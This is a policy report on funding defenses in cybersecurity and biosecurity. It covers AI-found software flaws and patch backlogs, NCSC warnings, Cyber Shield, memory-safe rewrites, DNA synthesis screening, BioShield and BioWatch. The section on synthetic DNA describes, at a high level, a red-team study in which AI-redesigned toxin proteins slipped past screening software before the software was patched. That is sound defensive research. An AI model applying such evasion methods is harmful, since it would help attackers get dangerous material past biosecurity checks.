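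Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organizations and in August announced $35 million in credits for patching, scanning and related work. The credits pay for more use of AI, which helps if AI can take over more of the checking and repair, but they don't directly pay for the time maintainers spend deciding whether a patch is safe.

### Did harm fall?

Software makers are fixing more flaws than before. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, said in November that big companies were fixing hundreds in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). But Horne thought the number of incidents might soon reach an unprecedented level.

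The share of flaws that attackers use has also been steady. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that it stayed near 1.4 percent as the year's total passed 100,000. At that share, the number of exploited flaws still doubles from 700 to 1,400 when the total rises from 50,000 to 100,000. Garrity's count of flaws exploited within a month of publication is more encouraging because it held steady in the first half of 2026, but it leaves out attacks that started more than a month after publication.

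VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 cataloged flaws that it traced to Anthropic. At the normal rate of 1.4 percent, they would have exploited about six. VulnCheck sees this as evidence that the flaws were never very dangerous. It could equally mean that the flaws were patched before attackers could exploit them, which was the purpose of Glasswing. The difference could also be due to chance, since the numbers are small and many of the flaws only recently became public.

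On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combined cheap open models or resold access with automated tools that security testers had built for defense. The NCSC said AI had let attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

The rise doesn't prove that defensive funding failed. Better AI helped defenders patch more flaws and attackers work faster in the same months, so comparing 2026 with 2025 mixes the two effects. The number of patches doesn't measure how many attacks they prevented. The share of flaws exploited also falls when AI adds thousands of trivial ones to the catalog, even if attackers do just as much damage. Some break-ins that began this year won't be discovered until later.

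Mosk's comparison of firms with and without early access gets closer to an answer, but it covers only a few months and counts exploited flaws, not losses. Anthropic could improve on it with little extra effort. It has more confirmed flaws than it can report, so it could choose at random which of several equally serious ones to report first. Researchers could later compare how many of the flaws reported first and how many of those reported later had been exploited by attackers. They would need a large sample. If attackers normally exploit 1.4 percent of flaws, a group of 1,000 would produce about 14 cases, and even a fall to seven could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 flaws in each group, a fall from 70 to 35 would be convincing.

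Such a trial would still miss most of what the NCSC saw in the autumn attacks. The agency said that none of the weaknesses exploited was new, and that the organizations at greatest risk were those that had neglected basic security. Finding more unknown flaws would therefore have done little to protect them.

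## Getting computer defenses adopted

The attacks that Britain's NCSC saw in the autumn of 2026 exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix. GAO describes a similar case from February, in which an attacker with little skill used stolen login details and several commercial AI services to break into devices. The devices had weak passwords and didn't ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. This second check is old and cheap, but someone in each organization has to pay for it, switch it on and handle complaints from staff.

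### Why defenders hold back

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in a post on its blog that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. The post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical whereas "all defensive problems are political problems."

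An attacker usually knows whether an attack worked, so an AI agent can try many variations and keep the ones that succeed. A defender rarely gets such a clear signal, because a month without incidents may mean that a new firewall rule worked or that nobody attacked.

Mistakes also hurt defenders more than attackers. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's point that a failed attack may do the attacker no harm, whereas a bad patch can cut off remote access for a whole company. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Chismon wrote that some board members see little difference between a botched defense that takes down their IT and an attack that does the same, except that they can confront the defenders.

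The security company CrowdStrike made such a mistake in July 2024, when it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the crashes cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. For comparison, Murphy and Stone put the worldwide losses from the WannaCry attack at more than $4 billion.

Delaying a patch can be reasonable. Suppose a company can install a patch today or test it for a week first. Installing it untested has a 1 percent chance of causing an outage that costs $300,000, for an expected loss of $3,000. Waiting has a 0.1 percent chance of letting in an attacker who does $2 million of damage, for an expected loss of $2,000, so the company should wait. If AI raises the chance of an attack that week to 0.5 percent, the expected loss from waiting rises to $10,000, and the company should install the patch immediately.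 But a manager whose bosses would punish an outage more than a break-in may still wait.

Chismon slightly overstates the contrast. Some defensive work also gives a clear signal. The teams in DARPA's contest, for example, could check whether a patch stopped a known attack. Attackers can't always tell whether somebody is watching them. Millions of people let their phones install security updates overnight, because the maker can try each update on a small share of devices first and stop if something breaks.

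Chismon thinks defenders can automate some work now. The NCSC's post includes a framework that rates an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. For example, blocking one suspicious web address on office laptops is easy to undo, while changing the settings of a power station's control system may not be. Chismon suggests starting with jobs such as summarizing threat reports for human analysts. He says organizations shouldn't wait for AI agents to protect them.

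GAO's November 2026 report lists more obstacles: the cost of AI tools, a shortage of people who know how to use them, and the difficulty of fitting them into existing systems. Experts also told GAO about fragmented regulation, poor data, and too little data sharing. The tools also give attackers a new target.

GAO offers policymakers 16 options without recommending any of them. Several would slow automation, for instance by requiring a person to authorize any AI action with serious consequences. Human approval is sensible when a tool's error rate is unknown, but an approval that takes an hour does little to stop an intruder who needs ten minutes. Expanding AI testing environments, another of GAO's options, could ease this conflict by letting defenders learn how often a tool makes mistakes before they rely on it in a live network.

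### Cyber Shield

Chismon's agency, the NCSC, hopes to overcome these problems with Cyber Shield, and parts of the plan need little from individual organizations. The NCSC wants to scan critical internet addresses across the country for exposed flaws and block known malicious domains automatically (Muncaster, 2026, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*). The blocking would extend a service the agency already provides to many public bodies.

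The harder part is building agents that find and fix flaws inside each organization's network. These agents would work under the organization's control and share what they learn with agents elsewhere. Each organization would therefore have to decide how much its agents could change without asking. Stan (2026) notes in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* that the Treasury, in its statement on the October funding, did not say when the tools will be in use or how far they will act without human oversight.

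The NCSC acknowledges "significant delivery challenges". An engineer at the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and slow patching would keep defenders from working at machine speed, and that public bodies might struggle to sustain the cost. If 5,000 organizations eventually joined, £60 million would come to £12,000 each, so the organizations would probably have to pay for most of the installation themselves.

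Kevin Marriott of Immersive, which sells security training, asked what would happen to the findings of a national scanner. Findings can pile up, as Project Glasswing's backlog shows. According to Stan, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that AI had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. The number of those flaws that officials had fixed would be a better measure of progress.

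Chismon's warning is compatible with Cyber Shield, since he describes safe autonomous defense as an unsolved research problem and the agency plans to publish a research agenda on it. For the next few years, though, the national scanning and blocking seem more likely than the autonomous agents to reduce harm.

### Trailing-edge organizations

Murphy and Stone call organizations that neglect security "trailing-edge", in contrast to companies such as Google, which have large security teams and change their defenses quickly. They cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Forty percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given any staff security training in the past year.

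Neglecting computer defenses was often a reasonable risk while skilled attackers were scarce. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding head, told Computer Weekly that companies "by and large, try to behave rationally". But in a November 2026 announcement, *Cyber chief*, the NCSC warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organizations exposed now that AI can find old weaknesses.

Large companies can be slow to adopt defenses too. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a critical flaw in it. Equifax's staff patched their systems within days but missed one old application. Chinese state hackers broke in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed at the end of July. Years earlier, auditors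 had told the company to automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its systems.

An AI tool that examined network traffic might have found the forgotten application. But Murphy and Stone point out that every company's network is different, so installing such a tool is slow and expensive. They expect AI code review to spread more easily, since programmers everywhere use the same few languages.

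They also argued in 2025 that writing patches faster would do little for these organizations. Software makers had fixed about 97 percent of the flaws reported by Google's Project Zero team before its deadline, usually 90 days. Glasswing's backlog shows that many open-source projects no longer fix flaws that quickly, but faster patch-writing would have done little for Equifax, which had the patch and failed to install it on one machine.

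Murphy and Stone recommend five changes for organizations:

- give one senior person the authority to approve security changes and, in rare cases, override other priorities
- measure how long patches take to reach every machine
- check a supplier's security record before signing a contract
- use AI tools to review any software the organization writes itself
- keep a complete list of systems and software

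Most of the work of adopting computer defenses takes management attention rather than much money. It is also hard to postpone, because if many companies wait for an attack before spending, they will all compete for the same small pool of security specialists, and the repairs may take years.

Murphy and Stone suggest that governments subsidize security audits for small firms and give people a right to sue companies that carelessly lose their data. They also recommend investing in technologies that protect organizations without requiring each one to act.

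### Languages that prevent a kind of flaw

One such technology is the memory-safe programming language. In older languages such as C and C++, a program can read or write parts of the computer's memory that it should not touch. An example is the Heartbleed flaw of 2014 in OpenSSL, software that encrypts web traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message, state that it was much longer and request it back. The server didn't check the length, so it also returned whatever was next in its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

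A memory-safe language makes memory errors nearly impossible. Java and Python check each access while the program runs, and Rust also checks much of the code before it can run. If a program tries to read the 1,000th item in a list of ten, it stops or reports an error instead of exposing other data in memory. Microsoft and the team behind Google's Chrome browser have each traced about 70 percent of their serious security flaws to memory errors.

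Preventing flaws at the source also avoids the delays of patching. Careful website owners could fix Heartbleed quickly, but owners of industrial controllers and network equipment had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. Some manufacturers had gone out of business, so their customers never got a fix.

Google has the best evidence from a large product. Its Android team began writing most new code in memory-safe languages around 2019 but left most of the old code alone.

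| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android's security flaws |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% |
| 2022 | 35% |
| 2024 | 24% |
| 2025 | Below 20% |

The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their falling share wasn't just the result of an increase in other kinds of flaw. In 2025 Google reported finding one potential memory flaw in about five million lines of Rust, which it fixed before release. At the historical rate for its C and C++ code, it would have expected about 5,000. Programmers also had to withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. That matters to defenders who, like Chismon's board members, worry about updates that break things.

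Android's security improved without a complete rewrite of its code because flaws in old code become rarer as people find and fix them. Google estimated that new code had 3.4 to 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Users only had to keep their phones up to date, but those whose phones were too old to run new versions did not benefit.

Memory safety does not prevent other kinds of flaws. Attackers breached Equifax through a flaw in Apache Struts, which was written in Java, a memory-safe language. Memory safety also does not stop an intruder with a stolen password. And Rust, another memory-safe language, lets programmers turn off some of its checks, which they sometimes need to do when working close to the hardware.

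Until recently, rewriting a large program was so expensive that few organizations considered it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust in 11 days. Anthropic's Claude did the work, supervised by one engineer. The old version was in Zig, which leaves more of the memory checks to the programmer than Rust does. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. The AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line.

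Those figures leave out salaries and don't measure how many flaws the new code avoids. Anthropic owns Bun, so it has an interest in the project looking good. A rewrite can copy a faulty login check, or add mistakes that years of use had removed from the old program. Still, the cost seems to have fallen enough to make more rewrites worthwhile. AI tools are now finding flaws that survived in old code for decades, which makes that code less safe than Google's estimate might suggest. Funders could start with programs that read files or messages from strangers and have thorough tests to catch a bad translation.

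### Certificates, mandates and lawsuits

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, certifies organizations that have five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user access and defenses against malicious software. Certified organizations must fix serious flaws within 14 days of an update's release. For the basic certificate, an assessor reviews the organization's answers to a questionnaire. A higher level adds a technical test.

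The government says that organizations with these protections make 92 percent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Much of that difference may arise because careful firms are more likely to get certified. Suppose careful firms have a 1 percent chance of making a claim each year and careless firms have a 12.5 percent chance. If all the careful firms and none of the careless ones get certified, certified firms will make 92 percent fewer claims even if certification has no effect. The true effect of certification is probably well above zero, because the scheme requires protections against many common attacks, but it could be far below 92 percent.

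A lottery would give a better answer. The NCSC has offered some small organizations free help with certification. If it had more applicants than places, it could choose among them at random and count serious breaches in both groups. If 2 percent of firms had a serious breach each year, 2,000 unsuccessful applicants would report about 40, and a count of 20 among 2,000 winners would be hard to explain by chance. Researchers would have to include winners who never finished certification, since leaving them out would bring back the original problem.

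Certification also doesn't reach firms that don't apply. Large companies can get some of these firms to apply by requiring their suppliers to be certified, as they are asked to do under Britain's voluntary pledge.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts the main duty on manufacturers, much as the immobilizer mandate did for cars. It covers most products with software that can connect to a device or network, from doorbells to operating systems. Manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and they must provide security updates for the product's expected life, normally at least five years. Where appropriate, automatic updates must be on by default. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

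The EU's Cyber Resilience Act entered into force in December 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages. From September 11, 2026, manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. Most other requirements apply from December 11, 2027, and only to products that go on sale or are substantially modified after that date. A router sold in 2025 could stay in use for years without the new protections.

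It is too early to know whether the law will reduce attacks. Dozens of security experts warned in 2023 that its reporting rule would give governments details of unpatched flaws, and that spies might steal or misuse those details.

A company has too little reason to prevent harm that falls mostly on other people. WannaCry is an extreme case of harm falling on others, since the attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom while causing billions in losses. Liability gives companies more reason to prevent such harm by threatening them with damages. Equifax paid at least $380 million in compensation, or about $2.60 for each person whose records it lost.

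Murphy and Stone would let people sue after a breach if the company had not followed reasonable security practices, which a law would define. Cyber Essentials could provide a first version of that definition. Murphy and Stone concede that the threat of lawsuits would mainly influence large firms, because small ones may not know about it. The EU has focused on products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and lets individuals claim for certain kinds of harm caused by defects, including missing security updates. A company can't use the directive to recover business lost to ransomware.

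### Paying the people who maintain shared software

Mandates on manufacturers don't pay the volunteers whose code those manufacturers use. The Cyber Resilience Act largely exempts noncommercial open-source projects, but it requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component to report it to the maintainers and share any fix it has written. That could save maintainers work if the fixes are good.

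PHP is a good test of what funding can achieve. About 70 percent of websites whose server language is known use PHP, according to OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026). On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let attackers run their own code on a web server. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reports that attempted attacks began almost immediately and that owners took hundreds of websites offline. The PHP project has only one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*.

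Public money had helped before the crisis. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for a security audit of PHP in 2024, and follow-up work found early signs of the problem behind one of the flaws. But repairing it safely required engineers who knew the code well enough to judge which existing websites and extensions a fix might break. OpenSSF, which promotes investment in open-source security, concludes that funders should pay for testing and repair as well as audits. The PHP Foundation also admits to weaknesses in how the project made decisions, which money alone may not fix.

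Steady salaries suit this work better than emergency grants because it takes time to learn a large program. Salaries are also cheap compared with other defenses. Cyber Shield's £60 million would employ 120 maintainers for five years at £100,000 a year each.

Even well-paid maintainers can't make website owners install a fix. The PHP project no longer updates version 8.1 or anything older, so it did not release the October patches for those versions. Some Linux distributors already adapt critical fixes for old versions, and a funder could pay for the same work. That would protect many sites whose owners won't upgrade, but it would also give those owners another reason not to upgrade.

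## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening orders for synthetic DNA depends on the roughly 1,000 companies that make DNA to order, whereas a software patch protects people only after millions of owners install it. If all of these companies checked what they were selling and to whom, someone with the design of a dangerous virus or toxin would have trouble turning it into physical material. Screening hinders attackers but, unlike a vaccine, doesn't make anyone less vulnerable to a disease.

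### From a file to a tube

A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Laboratories order DNA this way for work on vaccines, diagnostic tests, crops and industrial enzymes. In 2002 researchers built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which prompted private groups to start working on safeguards, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). By the mid-2000s, companies had software for screening orders voluntarily.

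RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) describes two checks that companies make when they screen an order. Software first compares the order with a database and flags the order if the closest match is a "sequence of concern", meaning one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The company also checks the customer's identity and employer, looks for the customer's name on lists of restricted buyers, and considers whether the order fits plausible research.

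Most flagged orders are legitimate, because vaccine researchers have good reasons to order pieces of a virus. An employee reviews each flagged order, and the company then fills it, asks for more information, changes it or refuses it. Companies told RAND that they knew whom to alert after refusing an order in Britain and the United States but not in the EU, and that they never learned what the authorities did with their reports.

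The software is good at recognizing known threats. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers a test without the answers, and every program caught more than 95 percent of the sequences of concern, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*. Many of the remaining disagreements were about what should count as dangerous.

### A weakness found and repaired

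These programs look for resemblance to known sequences, so they may miss a protein that does the same harm as a known toxin but has an unfamiliar sequence. AI design tools can propose such proteins. In 2023, Microsoft researchers and the biochemist David Baker tested whether the screening at four synthesis companies would catch AI-redesigned versions of the toxin ricin. Nearly all the versions passed the screening, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025).

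In October 2025, *Science* published the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested four screening programs on more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern. The programs' performance varied widely, and the weakest let most of the sequences through. The researchers then worked with the software's developers on patches. According to GlobalSpec, the programs caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The team withheld the riskiest details but let approved researchers apply for them.

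Funders of defense rarely get evidence this direct. The researchers staged an attack with known answers and measured the failure before and after the patch, so they didn't have to guess what would have happened without it. The developers could also install the patch in a few screening programs, and the companies that use those programs would benefit without having to develop their own.

The 97 percent figure, however, covers only the versions that a computer rated most likely to keep the original protein's function. It also isn't comparable to the near-total failure in 2023, which involved a single toxin. The patches were written for the kind of redesign that the researchers had tried, so a later design tool might produce sequences that the programs miss.

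A computer test also doesn't show that any of the redesigned proteins would have harmed anyone. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports that laboratories have confirmed the function of only some AI-designed proteins of this kind. If most of the 3 percent that escaped detection don't work, the remaining gap is smaller than it looks. But the computer's ratings could also be wrong in the other direction, and some versions rated unlikely to work might work. Finding out would require making toxins, so the uncertainty will probably last.

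The same team later tested whether the four patched programs could recognize redesigned sequences from short pieces. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports that two of them reliably did so with pieces of only 50 letters, and that upgrades improved the other two. The researchers still called for new methods. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues for software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles. Such software might also raise fewer false alarms over harmless genes from dangerous organisms.

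### Companies that don't check

None of this helps if the order goes to a company that doesn't screen. RAND cites a global map of 1,000 synthesis companies in 81 countries. Only 69 are known to screen, 16 are known not to, and the practices of the rest are largely unknown.

Counting companies overstates the gap in screening, because five large ones earn 45 to 50 percent of the world's gene synthesis revenue, and all five belong to an industry group whose members promise to screen. The group claims that its members represent about 80 percent of the market, but that figure dates from 2009 and nobody has verified it. Market share is also a poor measure of safety, because an attacker who wants to avoid screening needs only one willing supplier, however small.

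Companies have a reason not to screen orders. Those that screen pay for staff and sometimes deliver late, while most of the benefit goes to the public, as it did with hidden trackers in cars. Customers on a deadline may order elsewhere. Most of the companies RAND interviewed favored mandatory screening, because they can't compete on equal terms with companies that skip the checks. Free screening software reduces the cost, but companies said they spent more on training, labor and checking customers than on software.

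False alarms add to that cost. Companies now refuse fewer than one order in 100,000. RAND expects them to become more cautious once they face legal penalties, and the compliance experts it consulted predicted that companies would flag 0.5 to 4 percent of orders and release 95 to 99 percent of those after review. Suppose companies receive a million orders, flag 2 percent and release 97 percent of the flagged ones. Their staff would review 20,000 orders and refuse 600, which would cost €2 million at RAND's cautious estimate of €100 per review. If only one of the flagged orders came from an attacker, reviewers would have to stay alert while checking thousands of innocent ones.

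The burden on customers is modest. RAND estimates that a mandatory screening rule would raise the full cost of ordering DNA by about 20 percent. But DNA is usually less than 1 percent of a research budget, so total research costs would rise by at most 0.2 percent.

Benchtop synthesizers create a different gap because they print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no company sees the order unless the machine needs outside approval before printing. Manufacturers can build that check into new machines, as carmakers did with immobilizers, but many older machines are already in use.

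### What the law requires

Late in 2026, only the United States among these three has a binding rule, and it reaches only part of the market.

| Place | Binding | Voluntary or pending |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers, with the rule in full force from October 2027 | Screening for all other customers; Congress has not passed bills that would cover them |
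| United Kingdom | No general duty to screen | Government guidance from 2024; ministers are considering legislation |
| European Union | No EU-wide duty to screen | The proposed Biotech Act would make screening mandatory |

The White House issued the American policy on November 5, 2026. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that NIST has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

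The rule does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers may decide to screen all their customers anyway, but a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to start. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or replace old benchtop machines, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, which relays reporting by *Science*. In the same article, Kevin Esvelt of MIT objected that the 50-letter minimum leaves out shorter pieces, which a buyer could get from several suppliers. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

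A future president could also revise the policy. A Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would last longer and apply more widely. It would require every company that sells to American customers to screen orders, and would use audits and staged attacks to test compliance, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a House bill introduced in August as still in committee.

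Britain has been less strict, relying on voluntary guidance. In February 2026 the minister Patrick Vallance said the government was monitoring how many companies followed it (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). By August, ministers were considering a law change that would require laboratories to check customers and report suspicious orders (The Star, *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, 2026).

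The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act in December 2025. It would apply directly in every member state, but the European Parliament and national governments must first agree on a text. Health ministers first debated it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

### Better software or wider coverage

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of the philanthropic funder Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen by 2030 and 90 percent of providers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. A rough comparison based on these goals assumes that exactly 80 percent of equally popular companies screen, that each company that screens catches a dangerous order 90 percent of the time, and that the buyer places one order.

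| Situation | Chance of stopping a buyer who picks a company at random | Chance of stopping a buyer who knows which companies don't screen |
|---|---|---|
| The 2030 goals | 72% | 0% |
| The same coverage with perfect software | 80% | 0% |
| The same software at every company | 90% | 90% |

Wider coverage does better in both columns, and its advantage is much larger against an informed buyer, who can exploit gaps in the way Garfinkel and Dafoe described. This explains why Monrad and colleagues want to keep attackers unsure about which companies might let an order through. Keeping them unsure will be hard under a certification scheme, because honest researchers need to know which suppliers they may use.

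RAND reaches a similar result with a much larger model of the EU. It estimates that voluntary guidance would stop 1 percent of attacks, a rule tied to research funding 6 percent, and a mandatory rule 35 percent. The American policy resembles the funding rule, although it may do better if large suppliers apply it to all their customers. On ten-year averages, replacing the funding rule with a mandatory one would add about €520 million a year in costs and €3.2 billion in benefits, or roughly six euros of benefit for each extra euro of cost.

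Those percentages are estimates, and Sentinel Bio helped to fund the study. The benefits depend mainly on a forecast that a biological event as harmful as COVID-19 has about a 1 percent chance of happening each year. If the true chance is below 0.06 percent, a mandatory rule costs more than it is worth. RAND's summary gives the annual net benefit as €4.6 billion, but that is the figure for 2036, and the ten-year average is €3.5 billion. Even if the estimates are much too optimistic, the ranking of the three policies seems sound, because it follows from how easily a buyer can avoid each one.

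Universal coverage depends mostly on law rather than public spending. In RAND's model, governments would pay less than €20 million of the €660 million average annual cost of a mandatory rule, and companies and researchers would bear the rest. A government that wants more coverage should therefore pass the law first, then pay for inspectors, NIST's tests and help for small suppliers. Philanthropists can pay for free screening tools and for independent tests of whether companies do what they promise.

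Improving the screening software still deserves steady funding. If new design tools cut its detection rate to 30 percent, screening at every company would stop only 30 percent of dangerous orders. The 2025 repair suggests that a small group of specialists can fix such a weakness, provided somebody keeps looking for the next one. But the software already detects 97 percent of the sequences that matter most, so improving it further can add little today, while hundreds of companies may not be using it.

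No country can achieve universal screening by itself. In RAND's model, most attacks that get past a mandatory EU rule use suppliers outside the EU. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad because foreign companies want to sell to American customers. But those rules would give the United States no leverage over suppliers that don't need American customers.

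Some risks would remain even if every supplier screened. RAND attributes about half of the risk it studied to accidents, and about half of those accidents to laboratories that already have permission to handle dangerous pathogens. Screening wouldn't stop their orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that there are also many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. She considers screening necessary, but wants more money to go to vaccines and to preparing hospitals for the next pandemic, whether natural or deliberate.

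## Preparing for outbreaks with vaccines, detection and clean air

Governments have spent billions of dollars on vaccines, drugs and detectors in case DNA screening and other prevention fail. Some funders also want cleaner indoor air and better respirators, which could help against a new disease. People also use many of these defenses in natural outbreaks, so there is more evidence about them than about screening.

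### Why attackers have the advantage in biology

In 2025 Casey Aveggio and three colleagues at RAND published *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, which identifies five broad differences between attackers and defenders. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes them:

| Difference | Side it favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Attack | A pathogen multiplies by itself, while people have to develop, test, make and deliver a vaccine |
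| Cost | Attack | Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines and stockpiles cost billions |
| Range of threats | Attack | The attacker picks one pathogen, time and place, and the defender has to prepare for all of them |
| Tolerance for failure | Attack | An attacker can try again after a failure, while one missed pathogen could cause a catastrophe |
| Access to tools and knowledge | Defense | Defenders have more money and better laboratories, and can work openly |

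Aveggio and colleagues conclude that attackers have a distinct advantage today. They think defenders' one advantage may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it had to work in secret. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. It tried again two years later, releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killing more than a dozen people.

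RAND's list fits pandemics better than other biological attacks. Anthrax, for example, doesn't spread from person to person, so a defense that stops nine attacks in ten would prevent most of the harm. The cost comparison is also less discouraging than it looks, because much of the spending on defense helps against natural diseases too.

The newsletter writer aghuff argues in *The Defender's Advantage* that biotechnology can favor defenders, because a factory or design method built for one disease also helps with the next, while each attacker has to start from scratch. At its best, vaccine technology has worked this way. But attackers can also reuse published methods, and defenders build up an advantage only if someone keeps funding their work.

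### Project BioShield

Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for anthrax or smallpox, because almost nobody catches either disease. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tried to create a market for them. Project BioShield, which became law in 2004, lets the government promise to buy a medical countermeasure (a vaccine, drug or diagnostic for such a threat) up to ten years before it is ready. Congress set aside $5.6 billion for the first decade.

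In the first and largest contract, the government agreed to pay a small company, VaxGen, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The vaccine proved unstable, regulators refused to let a trial begin, and the government canceled the contract in December 2006, according to CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006).

GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) blames both the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and VaxGen. HHS signed the contract while the vaccine was still in early development and wanted 25 million doses within two years, which would have been unrealistic even for a large manufacturer. VaxGen accepted because it had few other sources of money. Neither side knew at the start what data regulators would require before allowing emergency use. The guaranteed purchase didn't solve VaxGen's scientific problems.

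Congress later took back or redirected $2.3 billion of the original $5.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. About 80 percent of the $2.3 billion went to advanced development, an earlier stage of the work that VaxGen had not finished when it signed its contract. HHS committed the other $3.3 billion to 12 countermeasures.

BioShield's funding eventually produced working defenses. By its twentieth anniversary, the program had funded 39 countermeasures and bought 27 products, according to *Project BioShield* (2024), a fact sheet from ASPR, the HHS office that runs it. The products include vaccines for anthrax, smallpox and Ebola, but also burn dressings and a nasal spray for opioid overdoses. Nobody can say how many lives the anthrax products saved, because there has been no large anthrax attack since 2001.

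Stockpiled vaccines also expire. GAO warned in 2007 that the government could lose over $100 million a year as its older anthrax vaccine went out of date. The following year HHS agreed to manage its stock jointly with the military, which vaccinates troops regularly and can use the oldest doses first.

The United States needed the smallpox vaccine Jynneos in 2022, when mpox, a related disease, spread through the country. The government had once held about 20 million doses, but nearly all had expired, and it had only 2,400 usable doses on hand when the outbreak began. It had more in storage in Denmark and eventually distributed over a million. Cases fell from August, partly because of the vaccine and partly because the men at greatest risk changed their behavior. The vaccine exists because of BioShield, but the delay in supplying it allowed the outbreak to grow for weeks.

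### BioWatch

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began running BioWatch in 2003 to detect an attack before anyone fell ill. Units in American cities draw air through filters, and technicians take the filters to laboratories that test for a short list of pathogens. A result can take up to 36 hours. That could still be fast enough to save many people exposed to anthrax, since antibiotics work best before symptoms start.

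The system had cost about $1 billion by 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times (2012). It produced 149 mistaken detections from 2003 through 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). Some came from harmless relatives of the bacterium that causes tularemia. DHS objected to the term "false positives" because the sensors had detected something real, but closing a subway station after each of these detections would still have meant about one needless closure a month.

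False alarms might be tolerable if BioWatch reliably detected attacks, but GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) found that DHS had no reliable evidence that it did. Officials said the system could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had never defined how sensitive it had to be to do that. They couldn't test it by releasing live anthrax in a city, so they relied on test chambers and harmless substitutes.

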